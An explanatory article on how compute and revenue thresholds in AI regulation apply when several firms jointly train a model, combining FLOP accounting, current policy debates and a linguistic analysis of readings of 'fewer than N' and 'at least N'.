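# How to Read Compute and Capability Thresholds When Several Actors Contribute

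## What do these thresholds count?

Laws and company safety policies on artificial intelligence (AI) often contain thresholds, which are numbers at which a duty, ban or exemption begins or ends. The number can refer to the computation used to train a model, a developer's yearly revenue, the chips in a data centre, the people able to do something dangerous, or the people harmed by an accident. When one company does everything, applying the number is mostly a matter of measurement. It is harder to apply to a cooperating group, meaning two or more legally separate actors that contribute to one result by arrangement, because each actor may stay under the number even though the result exceeds it.

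Suppose three independent companies train one model together, and the law sets a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for training. Each company carries out 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the threshold, but the model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, a fifth over it. Is the threshold met, and if so, by whom?

This question can be about what the rule's wording could mean, what a particular law provides, or which rule would best serve the law's purpose. An answer to one does not settle the others. For example, the wording of a threshold may allow the actors' shares to be added together while a definition elsewhere in the same law rules this out. A law may also rule it out even though doing so defeats the threshold's purpose.

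### Operations and speed

Computers store most of the numbers inside an AI model in floating-point notation, as a whole number multiplied by a power of some base. For example, 12.345 becomes 12345 × 10⁻³. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, and the total number of operations this takes is the model's training compute.

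A total number of operations (FLOP) is easy to confuse with a speed in operations per second (FLOP/s), partly because the abbreviations look alike. Chips and clusters have a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. A cluster that sustains 10¹⁸ FLOP/s needs about 116 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If each of the three companies owns such a cluster and they work in parallel, each finishes its 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about 46 days.

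Some proposed rules limit both training compute and hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals for international AI agreements, lists one that would prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP and clusters faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Another would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require licensing or monitoring from 10²² FLOP upwards, but it sets its hardware limit as a number of chips (16 Nvidia H100s) rather than a speed. A hardware limit applies to machines regardless of what they are working on, while a training threshold applies to a piece of work regardless of how many machines shared it.

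There are two usual ways to estimate the total, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, calls hardware-based and parameter-based. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time. The parameter method, for an ordinary language model, uses a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. The three companies' model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, so its total is 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware method gives each company's share directly, but a regulator who uses the parameter method can work out the shares only by knowing which company processed which text.

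### The parts of a threshold

Whatever it measures, a threshold has five parts. They are worth separating because cooperation disturbs only some of them.

| Part | What it settles | In the case of the three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What one measures: operations, money, chips, people | Operations performed in training |
| Counting unit | The thing whose total one compares with the number: a person, a corporate group, a model, a cluster, an incident | Unclear: the model, or each company |
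| Period | The stretch of time over which amounts add up | The whole training of the model |
| Number | The figure, with its "more than" or "at least" | More than 10²⁵ |
| Consequence | The duty, ban or exemption, and who is subject to it | The duties are known, but not who bears them |

If the law counts operations per company, each of the three companies has a total of 4 × 10²⁴, so none meets the threshold and none has any duties. If it counts them per model, the threshold is met, but the law must still determine who, if anyone, bears the duties, such as reporting to a regulator. That could be the company that organised the project, the one that releases the model, or all three jointly. It could also be nobody, if the law imposes its duties only on a company that has itself performed more than 10²⁵ operations. Choosing the counting unit therefore doesn't determine who bears the duties,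 and measuring the operations more accurately wouldn't resolve either question.

Existing rules and proposals use different counting units. The revenue test in California's frontier AI law counts the revenue of a corporate group over a year. According to the National Law Review, it combines a developer's gross revenue for the preceding calendar year with that of its affiliates, the companies linked to it by ownership or control. A Michigan bill measures spending instead of computation. As the Reason Foundation describes it in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill applies to an entity that spent at least $100 million over the past year and at least $5 million on any one model, so its test counts by both entity and model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company record all the computing it uses for any purpose, in hours of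 chip time. For the three companies, that would produce three separate totals.

The affiliate clause is an aggregation rule, which specifies whose contributions to add up, and over what period, before comparing the total with the threshold. It doesn't combine the three companies' contributions, because none of them owns or controls another. They are linked only by a contract and a shared model.

The difference between "more than" and "at least" matters only when the total exactly equals the threshold. That will practically never happen with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but it can easily happen with a threshold of five people. A phrase such as "fewer than five" is also ambiguous when the people work together.

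### Amounts, actors and exemptions

Some thresholds measure amounts, such as operations, dollars or chips. Others count actors, such as the developers who have a certain technique or the people who could carry out an attack. Treating a group as one actor raises the amount but lowers the count. If the three companies are treated as one, the computation rises from 4 × 10²⁴ operations each to 1.2 × 10²⁵, while the number of developers falls from three to one. A safety policy might, for example, lift its restrictions on a technique once at least three developers have it, because there is then little left to protect. The three companies would meet that threshold only if they were counted separately.

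Thresholds on victims work like amounts and are usually counted per incident. California's legislators defined catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly analysis of September 2025. Three connected accidents with 20 deaths each would exceed 50 deaths if counted as one incident, but not if counted as three.

It also matters whether a threshold imposes a duty or exempts people from one. The threshold in the opening case imposes duties, but legislators use others as exemptions. In July 2025, a California Assembly committee tried to avoid overburdening small startups by requiring a "large developer" to have $100 million in annual revenue as well as meet the existing compute threshold. By September the figure was $500 million. Formally, the revenue requirement is a second condition for the same duty, but it works as an exemption for everyone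 below the line. Under the July version, three partners with revenues of $40 million each would be exempt if a regulator assessed them separately, but not if it combined their revenues to get $120 million. Such an exemption gives a business a reason to stay small on paper, for example by dividing a project among several firms.

### How good a measure is compute?

Regulators count operations, which are harmless in themselves, as a rough sign of what a model will be able to do. The evidence for this connection comes from scaling laws, which describe how a language model gets better at predicting the next piece of text as its training compute grows. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models that show the trend clearly. They also report that compute is a weaker predictor of the things people care about. It weakly predicts average performance over many tasks and does not reliably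 predict performance on any single task.

Compute's practical advantages may matter as much. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Heim and Koessler conclude in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is currently the most suitable metric for a first filter. They add that it is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not by itself determine what a developer must do. Pistillo and colleagues likewise treat a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny. Another argument is that training above a high threshold costs millions of dollars, so the threshold does not affect small companies and universities. This argument is weaker when groups cooperate, because three medium-sized firms can together pay for a model that none could afford alone, and the total is then a poor guide to how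 rich each firm is.

Critics' most technical complaint concerns what goes into the sum. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training) and then train it further, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*, published in 2025 by the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that an operation used to train a model to reason improved its capability much more than one used in pre-training. For o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the computation used to pre-train GPT-4o. A plain sum counts both kinds of operation equally. It also omits inference, the computation used to run a model, although more inference can produce better answers. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the existing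 regimes, finds none that attaches an obligation to inference and concludes that compute thresholds remain useful only for preliminary screening.

*Small models, big threats* (2026) compares attacks that need little computation with everyday workloads such as transcribing customer calls, filtering spam and predicting protein shapes. Lowering a compute threshold enough to block these attacks would also disrupt much of this everyday work.

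In late 2026 the main thresholds are 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that about 30 publicly available models were above 10²⁵ in April 2025 and two were above 10²⁶. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2028. People disagree about whether to raise or lower the thresholds. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators could concentrate on the ten or twenty most advanced models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold in the United States to 10²⁵. In support of this, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that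 advanced the frontier, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected to the lower figure a few days before. He said that 10²⁵ would impose costs on smaller developers and is about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). McCandlish's disclosure casts doubt on that gap for the frontier as a whole, since most of this year's Claude models are less than ten times above 10²⁵. Sacks may still be right about other companies, because most of them keep their figures secret and Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. His concern about costs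 does not depend on where the frontier is.

Part of the disagreement is about what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to keep the list short enough for a regulator to handle has to rise as more companies reach it, while one meant to cover every model with a given level of ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient. California will have to take a position by 1 January 2027, the deadline for its Department of Technology to report to the legislature on whether to update the definitions, under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses limits based on pre-training loss, the model's error in predicting text, instead of compute. Loss would reflect better algorithms, which a count of operations misses, but it does not account for reinforcement learning.

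All of these positions assume that the regulator knows the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the jurisdictions it examines rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of detecting training spread "across reporting boundaries". The three companies in the opening case could each truthfully report 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and a regulator with only those three numbers would have no sign that a model above the threshold exists.

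## What can "fewer than N" and "at least N" mean when actors work together?

"The three companies used more than 10²⁵ operations" is true of the companies in the opening case as a group but false of each one. English grammar doesn't mark the difference. *Plurals* (Winter and Scha, 2014), a survey of the linguistics of plural nouns, gives the everyday example "Mary and Sue weigh 50kg", which can mean that each of them weighs 50kg or that they weigh 50kg together.

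Linguists call the reading about each member distributive and the reading about the members as one body collective. Some verbs strongly favour one reading. Champollion, in *Distributivity, collectivity, and cumulativity*, tests for this by comparing a sentence with and without "each". "Three people sneezed" and "Three people each sneezed" imply one another, so sneezing is distributive. "Three people met" becomes unacceptable when "each" is added, so meeting is collective. "Three people built a raft" is mixed, because they may have built one raft together or three rafts separately. "Used more than 10²⁵ operations" is mixed in the same way.

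A rule that mentions both a number of actors and an amount allows two more readings, the cumulative and the existential.

### Two totals, or one suitable group

Remko Scha, who co-wrote that survey, had described the cumulative reading in 1981. His example was "600 Dutch firms have 5000 American computers". On the distributive reading, each firm has 5,000 computers, which makes three million if they share none. Scha pointed out that the sentence can also report two totals: 600 Dutch firms have at least one American computer, and Dutch firms have 5,000 American computers in all. One firm could then have 4,401 computers and the other 599 one each. Scha's grammar gave each of the sentence's two noun phrases three readings, which made nine combinations, and he argued that none of them yields the cumulative reading.

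A computer that two firms own jointly counts once in Scha's second total. Similarly, if two firms share a cluster and both report every training operation it performed, adding their reports counts each operation twice. The sums below assume that each operation belongs to only one firm.

The existential reading is clearest in an example from *Few and fewer* (Solt 2007): "Fewer than ten of our employees do 90% of all the work." A manager who says this means that some group of nine or fewer employees does 90% of the work. In a firm of 200 people, this can be true even if all 200 do some work.

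Solt and some other linguists call this reading "cumulative", but the term has two definitions. Kanazawa and Shimada, in *Toward a Logic of Cumulative Quantification*, compare them using the sentence "Three boys kissed five girls". In Scha's version, the total number of boys who kissed a girl must be three, and the total number of girls whom a boy kissed must be five. A weaker version, which they take from the linguist Manfred Krifka, requires only that there be some three boys and some five girls such that each of these boys kissed at least one of these girls and each of these girls was kissed by at least one of these boys. If a fourth boy kissed a sixth girl, the sentence would be false in Scha's version but still true in Krifka's. A lawyer who looks up whether "fewer than five firms" has a cumulative reading will find that it does, but the answer may refer to either version. It is safer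 to keep "cumulative" for Scha's version and call the weaker one "existential", because it requires only that a suitable group exist. The EU AI Act uses "cumulative" computation in a third sense, to mean the sum over the training of one model.

To write the readings as formulas, let a(i) be the number of operations that firm i used. For a group S with at least one member, let a(S) be the sum of its members' operations and #S the number of members. C is the group of contributors, meaning every firm that used any operations. J(S) means that the firms in S carried out one joint project of at least A operations.

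| Reading | When "Fewer than N firms used at least A operations" is true | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Fewer than N firms reached A alone | #{i : a(i) ≥ A} < N |
| Collective | Some group of fewer than N firms reached A in one joint project | There is an S with #S < N and J(S) |
| Existential | Some group of fewer than N firms has a sum of at least A | There is an S with #S < N and a(S) ≥ A |
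| Cumulative | There are fewer than N contributors, and their total is at least A | #C < N and a(C) ≥ A |

For "at least N firms", each row has "≥ N" in place of "< N". The collective and existential rows differ only in the condition the group must meet. Two rivals whose separate projects happen to add up to A satisfy a(S) ≥ A but not J(S), because they did nothing jointly.

### Frowning and lifting a piano

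Whether "fewer than five" sets a ceiling depends on what the sentence goes on to say about the group. The clearest demonstration is a pair of sentences from Buccola (2015), in *Maximality in the Semantics of Modified Numerals*, a doctoral thesis on numbers with a qualifier, such as "less than five" or "between two and four". (Buccola writes "less than" where many people would write "fewer than", and means the same by it.)

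"Less than five students frowned" sets an upper limit. It is false if five or more students frowned and true if none did. Buccola confirms the second point by adding "Every morning last week" to the front of the sentence. The longer sentence is still true if no students frowned on some of those mornings.

"Less than five students lifted the piano together" behaves differently on both counts. Suppose three semantics students lift the piano together, and seven phonology students also lift it together. The sentence is true because of the three, and the larger group doesn't make it false. If the only people who lifted the piano were three professors, the sentence is false, because it is true only if at least one group of fewer than five students lifted the piano. If "Every morning before school last week" is added to the front, a single morning on which no students lifted the piano makes the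 sentence false.

The difference is whether something true of a group must also be true of all its subgroups. If ten students frowned, then any three of them frowned, and so did each one. But if ten students lifted a piano together, it doesn't follow that any three of them lifted it, and perhaps no three of them could.

It would be convenient if "less than five students" always meant "some group of less than five students". That works for the piano but fails badly for frowning. The proposed meaning would be:

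There is an S such that #S < 5, the members of S are students, and S frowned.

If ten students frowned, the condition still holds, because any one of them, say Ann, is a group of fewer than five students who frowned. The same argument works for a hundred frowning students. The sentence therefore sets no upper limit and means only that at least one student frowned. This also makes it false when nobody frowned, although it should then be true.

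This is van Benthem's problem, which Ben-Avi and Winter, in *Monotonicity and Collective Quantification*, trace to a warning in a 1986 book by the logician Johan van Benthem. In their version the result is even worse. If the theory admits a group with no members, "Less than five students smiled" is true whatever happens, because the empty group has fewer than five members and none of them failed to smile. (The similar name "van Benthem's puzzle" refers to something else. Brasoveanu, in *Modified Numerals as Post-suppositions*, uses it for the two-totals reading of sentences such as "Exactly three boys saw exactly five movies".)

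A safety policy can run into the same problem. Suppose a company promises to keep a technique secret while fewer than three developers have it. Everyone would take this to mean fewer than three in total, because each developer has the technique separately. On a purely existential reading, though, the promise would never lapse. Even if twenty developers had the technique, any one of them would still be a group of fewer than three that had it. "At least three developers have it" avoids this problem because if some group of three or more has the technique, the total is also three or more.

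Whether "fewer than N" sets a ceiling depends on whether the property passes down to smaller groups, not on whether the verb is collective. "Gather" is collective, because one person can't gather, but if a thousand students gathered, then some two of them did too. Buccola observes that "Less than five students gathered" therefore sets a ceiling, just as the frowning sentence does.

When a sentence contains two numbers, what is true of a whole group can carry over to its parts for only one of them. "Less than ten chickens laid more than twenty eggs between them" sets no upper limit on the number of chickens, because it can be true even if a flock of twenty also laid more than twenty eggs. "These chickens laid less than ten eggs between them" limits the number of eggs. The two differ because a flock that laid ten eggs also laid any three of those eggs, whereas a smaller flock need not have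 laid all ten. Champollion gives an example with the same structure. If six police officers killed Bonnie and Clyde, it follows that the officers killed Bonnie, but not that one particular sheriff killed the pair.

"Fewer than five firms used at least 10²⁶ operations between them" has the same structure as the sentence about ten chickens. It can mean that some group of fewer than five firms together used that much. The number five still matters on this existential reading, because five firms can together reach a total that no four of them reach. Linguists disagree about how grammar produces the two kinds of reading, but the contrast doesn't depend on any of their theories.

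Several speakers Buccola consulted did hear a ceiling in "Less than five soldiers surrounded the castle". He attributes this to their knowledge that usually only one group surrounds any given castle, so news of a small group suggests that there was no large one. "Four soldiers surrounded the castle" leaves the same impression without using "less than". Similarly, "Fewer than five firms trained this model together" will sound like a ceiling because the model had only one set of makers. A law covers many projects at once, so the difference between a ceiling and an existential claim can become apparent.

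His other qualification concerns "at most". When one group of three and another of seven have lifted the piano, Buccola finds "At most three students lifted the piano together" much harder to accept than the same sentence with "less than". "Up to three" behaves similarly, and he leaves the explanation to later research. A drafter who replaces "fewer than five" with "at most four", which is the same number when counting whole firms, may therefore introduce a ceiling without intending to.

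### Seven firms

We can apply the sentence "Fewer than five firms used at least 10²⁶ operations between them" to two situations with seven firms each. For simplicity, we count in units of 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is 10.

| | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Total | 16 | 14 |
| Distributive | True: no firm reached 10 alone | True: no firm reached 10 alone |
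| Existential | True: the two largest firms reached 11 | False: four firms reached only 8 |
| Cumulative | False: seven firms took part | False: seven firms took part |

The distributive row does not apply to the sentence as it stands. Buccola notes that "between them" forces a reading about what a group did in combination. Legislation often lacks such words, however, and "Fewer than five firms used at least 10²⁶ operations" can be distributive. On that reading it is true in both cases, because the number of firms that each used that many operations is zero, which is fewer than five. It would also be true if nobody had trained anything.

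Case one closely resembles an example of Buccola's in which three semantics students drink fifteen beers and seven phonology students drink five. "Between two and four students drank more than ten beers between them" is true because of the semantics students, although ten students drank twenty beers in all. The five small firms in case one correspond to the phonology students. They contributed, but the claim about the small group is true without counting them.

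The existential and cumulative readings also respond differently to extra partners. Suppose there are only the two large firms, with 6 and 5 units. The sentence is true on both readings, since two firms used 11 units. Now the two firms bring in three more and give each one thousandth of a unit of the work. The sentence becomes false on the cumulative reading, because five firms have contributed, but stays true on the existential reading. If the sentence triggers a duty, the cumulative reading lets the two large firms escape it by handing over a tiny share of the work. If it grants an exemption, adding the same partners would make them lose it on that reading.

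The table has no row for the collective reading, because the contributions alone don't show which firms worked together.

### Tests when any set of firms counts

If we assume for now that any set of firms can count as a group, even one whose members have never dealt with each other, then each phrase has a short test on the existential reading.

"Fewer than N" seems to require checking every group of up to N − 1 firms, and seven firms already form 98 groups of four or fewer. One group is enough. List the firms from the largest contribution to the smallest and take the first N − 1. No other group of that size can have a larger sum, since replacing any of its members with a firm from further down the list can only lower the sum or leave it unchanged. A group with fewer members can't do better either, because adding a firm never reduces a sum. So:

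**"Fewer than N firms used at least A operations between them" is true, on the existential reading, exactly when the N − 1 largest contributions add up to at least A.**

If there are fewer than N − 1 contributors, the sum includes all of them. In case one, the four largest contributions are 6, 5, 1 and 1, which total 13, so the sentence is true. In case two, they total 8, so it is false. Economists do the same sum when they measure market concentration by the combined share of the four largest firms, and the existential reading also amounts to a claim about concentration.

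"At least N" works the other way round. Suppose that some group of N or more contributors reaches A. Add every other contributor to it. The group still has at least N members, and its sum can only have grown. So if any group passes, the group of all contributors passes, and that is the only one to check:

**"At least N firms used at least A operations between them" is true, on the existential reading, exactly when there are at least N contributors and everyone's total is at least A.**

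Every member must be a contributor. Otherwise, four bystanders could nominally join a firm that used 10 units alone, and that firm's work would count as the work of "at least five firms."

The condition for "at least N" is the same as under the cumulative reading, so the two readings always agree as long as any set of contributors may count, and a court would not need to choose between them. With "fewer than N", the readings can give different results, as case one shows. The cumulative reading is more demanding. If there are fewer than N contributors and they reach A in total, then a group of fewer than N firms has reached A, but the reverse doesn't follow.

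Stranger still, "fewer than five" and "at least five" can both be true of the same facts. In case one, the two largest firms used at least 10²⁶ operations between them, so fewer than five firms did. All seven firms together also used at least that many, so at least five firms did. A law that prescribed one procedure for "fewer than five" and another for "at least five" would prescribe both. On the distributive reading, exactly one of the two phrases is true in any given case. On the cumulative reading, they can't both be true, but both are false if the total falls short of the amount.

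The total and the number of firms are sometimes, but not always, enough to apply the test for "fewer than N". The four largest of seven contributions always make up at least four sevenths of the total, because their average can't be below the average of all seven. So if the total is 17.5 units or more, the four largest reach at least 10, and the existential sentence is true however the firms divided the work. If the total is below 10, the sentence is false. The totals in cases one and two are 16 and 14, which fall between these limits, so the answer depends on the individual shares.

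Kanazawa and Shimada prove a similar result for things that come in whole units and may have several owners. Applied to Scha's firms, their rule implies that if 600 firms have 5,000 computers between them, then at least one group of 599 of those firms has at least 4,992. Leaving a firm out removes only the computers it solely owns. At least one firm must be the sole owner of eight or fewer, because 600 firms with nine each would need 5,400. We can therefore infer something about a subgroup from the group's total, even when the subgroup doesn't have the full amount.

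### When only actual partners count

Letting any set of firms count is generous. The two largest firms in case one might be bitter rivals, and then it would be odd to treat their 11 units as a joint achievement, so a rule about cooperation needs a list of the groups that count.

Linguists handle this with a cover, which is a list of groups, supplied by the context, that together include everyone or everything under discussion. In an example from Winter and Scha, a shop sells four shoes in pairs. "The shoes cost $75" can mean that each pair costs $75, and the cover then consists of the two pairs. They also give the example "Rodgers, Hammerstein and Hart wrote musicals", which is true although the three never wrote one together. Rodgers worked first with Hart and later with Hammerstein, so the cover contains two overlapping partnerships. The number of possible covers rises from 109 for three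 people to 32,297 for four.

Winter and Scha doubt that grammar makes as much use of covers as some theories suppose. A shopkeeper who says "These four shoes cost $75" is unlikely to mean $75 for each of two pairs, although "The shoes cost $75" could mean that. Mentioning a number seems to make readers less likely to think of the pairs. This gives drafters a reason not to rely on readers to work out the right groups when a rule uses a phrase like "five firms". The survey also gives a reason not to merge groups freely. If A and B met, and C and D met, it is far from obvious that A, B, C and D met. Likewise, adding up the operations of two joint training projects doesn't make them one project.

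This version of case one uses different lists of groups. The contributions are still 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the amount to reach is still 10. Each firm puts all of its operations into the project in question.

| Who cooperated | Groups that count | "Fewer than five firms" | "At least five firms" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, on one model | Only the whole consortium | False | True |
| All seven, on one model | The consortium and every part of it | True | True |
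| The two largest firms; the others worked alone | The pair, and each single firm | True | False |
| The firm with 6 and three small firms; the firm with 5 and two small firms | The two partnerships | False | False |

All four combinations of answers occur, although each firm contributes the same amount in every row. In the last row, the partnerships reach 9 and 7 units, so neither passes, even though the total for all seven firms is 16. The short test for "at least five" no longer works either. In the third row, there are seven contributors and their total is high enough, but no cooperating group has five members.

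The tests still work, with some changes, if they are applied to each consortium separately. If every part of a consortium counts as a group, "fewer than N" is true when the N − 1 largest contributions within some consortium add up to at least the amount. If only whole consortia count, it is true when some consortium has fewer than N members and its total reaches the amount. In both cases, "at least N" is true when some consortium has at least N members and its total reaches the amount, because the whole consortium has the most members and the largest sum.

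The first two rows describe the same consortium, and the answer to "fewer than five" depends on whether two of its seven members count as a group in their own right. One can argue either way. The two largest firms used 11 units between them as partners, and the presence of five minor partners doesn't change that. But all seven firms trained the model together, and the project might have failed without the other five's data or engineers.

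The right reading depends largely on the verb. "Used" and "contributed" describe amounts, and the amount two partners used is the same whatever the others did. "Trained" describes an achievement, like lifting the piano, and what seven firms achieved together isn't automatically an achievement of any two of them. So "fewer than five firms used at least 10²⁶ operations between them" fits the second row fairly well, while "fewer than five firms together trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations" fits the first. The "trained" wording is collective in the strict sense because it refers to one group of firms that carried out the whole project. A definition in the law could override either verb.

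Scha's 1981 work includes another way of counting that suits a list of cooperating groups. He suggested that "Six boys gathered" can be true when two groups of three boys each gathered. Ben-Avi and Winter describe the general method: find every group that succeeded, count all the individuals who belong to at least one such group, and compare that count with the stated number. A rule that applied while "fewer than five firms have taken part in training a model above 10²⁶ operations" would naturally work this way, because it limits the number of participants in successful projects. With whole consortia as the groups, the count in case one is seven if all seven firms trained one model, two if only the largest pair reached the amount, and zero for the two partnerships that fell short. Those two partnerships satisfy "fewer than five" on this count, although they failed the existential test in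 the table.

Whether parts count matters even more when the amount is a maximum. If a group used less than 10²⁶ operations, so did every smaller group within it. The property passes from a group to its parts, as frowning does, so van Benthem's problem returns. Suppose that a law exempts any group of fewer than five firms that together used less than 10²⁶ operations, and that the seven equal firms of case two train one model together. The consortium fails both conditions because it has seven members and used 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. But four of its members together used 8 × 10²⁵, and the other three together used 6 × 10²⁵. All seven firms are therefore exempt if parts of a consortium count as groups, but none is exempt if only the whole consortium counts.

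## Which readings do people accept, and how do linguists explain them?

The judgments about pianos, chickens and beers come mostly from linguists consulting their own intuitions and asking a few other speakers. This method can miss a reading that affects people without their noticing. In *Between 3 and 5 sometimes means at least 3*, Paul Marty, Emmanuel Chemla and Benjamin Spector used pictures of coloured dots to look for such a reading.

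### Judging pictures of red dots

They started from the prediction that, on an existential reading, "Between three and five linguists are bald" should be true even when seven are, though nobody had reported hearing the sentence that way. This is van Benthem's problem with an explicit upper limit.

Sixteen people saw arrays of dots with sentences such as "Between 3 and 5 dots are red". They rated each sentence on a continuous scale from 0% (not a correct description) to 100% (correct). Two new groups of eleven did the same with other wordings. The average ratings were:

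| Sentence | People | Too few red dots | Number fits | Too many red dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Between n and n+2 dots are red" | 16 | 5% | 85% | 33% |
| "The number of red dots is comprised between n and n+2" | 11 | 3% | 86% | 10% |
| "n dots are red" | 11 | 4% | 99% | 78% |

The 33% is an average position on the scale, not the share of people who accepted the sentence. A third of the participants may have accepted it fully, or all of them may have been unsure. The experiment in the second row used the same design but a sentence that refers directly to the number. The rating there fell to 10%, which did not differ significantly from the 3% for clearly false cases. The 78% in the last row is less surprising, since "three dots are red" can easily mean at least three.

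In a further experiment, 33 people answered "true" or "false", and took longer when there were too many red dots, whichever answer they gave. The same delay occurred with "some dots are red" and "n dots are red", which have two well-known readings, but not with "at least" and "at most" sentences shown with the same pictures. The three researchers later called such readings "phantom readings", because they affect how people process a sentence but hardly affect what people take it to mean.

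Rong's master's thesis, *Plurals under quantification* (2025), which Spector supervised, gives a reason to be cautious about ratings on a scale. Participants judged sentences like "Every box contains books" when some boxes held one book and others several. Their ratings varied with the mix of boxes, so an intermediate rating need not indicate a second reading. Rong found similar gradual effects in Mandarin, but people accessed the readings to different degrees, so results for English may not carry over to other languages. For the dot experiment, the second row of the table removes much of the worry about intermediate ratings. The experiment's 86% rating for fitting pictures also suggests that the unusual phrase "comprised between" did not put people off.

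The dot experiments differ greatly from applying a threshold to cooperating firms. Each dot is red on its own, so the pictures show nothing like a joint project. The ambiguous sentences used "between" rather than "fewer than", and the participants were describing pictures, not applying a rule. Someone reading a statute can consult definitions and often has a stake in the answer. Still, the results suggest that people take an upper limit more strictly when the sentence explicitly mentions "the number of" things.

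### Three explanations of one sentence

We can compare three linguistic theories on the sentence "Fewer than five firms used at least 10²⁶ operations between them". In the first case, seven firms contributed 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 units of 10²⁵ operations, and the threshold is 10 units.

Buccola, partly in joint work with Spector, lets the grammar produce two meanings and then discards any in which the number makes no difference. One is the existential reading, which is true in case one. The other is a ceiling reading, which is true if the largest number of firms that together reached 10 units is below five. All seven firms together used 16 units, so that number is seven and the sentence is false on this reading. The ceiling reading differs from the cumulative reading when no group of firms reached 10 units. Buccola then sets the largest number to zero, which makes the ceiling reading true,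 while the cumulative reading is false.

Buccola's rule blocks a meaning if changing the number in the sentence would not change that meaning. On its existential meaning, "Fewer than five firms went bankrupt" is true whenever at least one firm went bankrupt. Replacing "five" with "four" or "six" makes no difference, so the rule blocks this meaning and only the ceiling remains. In the sentence about operations, the number does affect the existential meaning. In case two, with seven equal firms, "fewer than five" is false on that meaning but "fewer than six" is true, so the rule allows it.

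It also leaves the ceiling in place, which is a problem because Buccola doubts that people hear a ceiling in the piano sentence. He discusses awkward examples from Philippe Schlenker about members of parliament. In one, a speaker warns that there can be no stable government when "less than 350 MPs form a stable coalition". The speaker means that no coalition has 350 or more members, which is a ceiling. But "less than 50 MPs formed a stable coalition" can describe a small coalition that held its own against a rival with 360 members. Only some speakers accept the ceiling reading, and Buccola suspects that it depends on the verb. This disagreement matters for legal thresholds because most of them are conditionals, like the warning.

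Brasoveanu proposes collecting everyone and everything involved before checking any number. His example is "Exactly three boys saw exactly five movies", read as a claim about two totals. Suppose three boys saw five movies between them, and a fourth boy saw only a sixth movie. The sentence is false, because four boys saw six movies. But if we check the number of movies while still choosing the boys, we get the different claim that three is the largest number of boys who saw exactly five movies between them. That claim is true. Brasoveanu avoids this mistake by collecting all the boys who saw a movie and all the movies they saw before counting either.

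For the firms, this means collecting every contributor and every operation, which gives the cumulative reading. This procedure doesn't single out the two largest firms, so by itself it doesn't explain the existential reading.

Haslinger and Schmitt, in *Cumulative readings of modified numerals*, argue from German examples that the position of a phrase like "exactly two papers" matters. In one example, two teaching assistants required Carl "to read exactly two papers and summarize a book". This can be true if one assistant assigned him one paper and the other assigned a second paper and the book, so that only their combined requirements include two papers. Haslinger and Schmitt conclude that the phrase must introduce the groups of papers where it stands, inside the description of the tasks, while its upper limit of two applies to the whole sentence.

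Their theory therefore gives "fewer than five firms" two components, groups of the right size and groups that are too big. Normally, the sentence is true if a group of the right size fits the description and no group that is too big does. In case one, the two largest firms form a group of the right size that fits, but all seven form a group that is too big and also fits, so the sentence is false. The existential reading, which has no such ceiling, is possible only if the phrase has another plural in its scope, which is roughly the part of the sentence it governs. "Fewer than five firms" has "at least 10²⁶ operations" in its scope, so this reading should be available. If English works like German here, "At least 10²⁶ operations came from fewer than five firms" should keep its ceiling, because no plural follows the phrase.

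However, word order does not fully explain these readings. Zhang's example in *Modified numerals revisited*, "Fewer than 20 eggs were laid by these 10 chickens", still limits the number of eggs, although another plural follows. Conversely, the only other noun phrase in the piano sentence, "the piano", is singular, yet Buccola hears no upper limit. Haslinger and Schmitt's proposed condition is more plausible for sentences with several plurals than for group actions in general.

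### Objections to blocking

Zhang's main complaint is that Buccola and Spector's grammar produces too many readings. Their rule removes the existential meaning from sentences about smiling but cannot remove the ceiling from sentences about lifting a piano together. Further evidence comes from the word "any", which is normally acceptable with a ceiling, as in "Fewer than 4 boys ate any soup". If the grammar gave "Fewer than 4 boys surrounded any table" a ceiling reading, that sentence should also be acceptable, but it is not.

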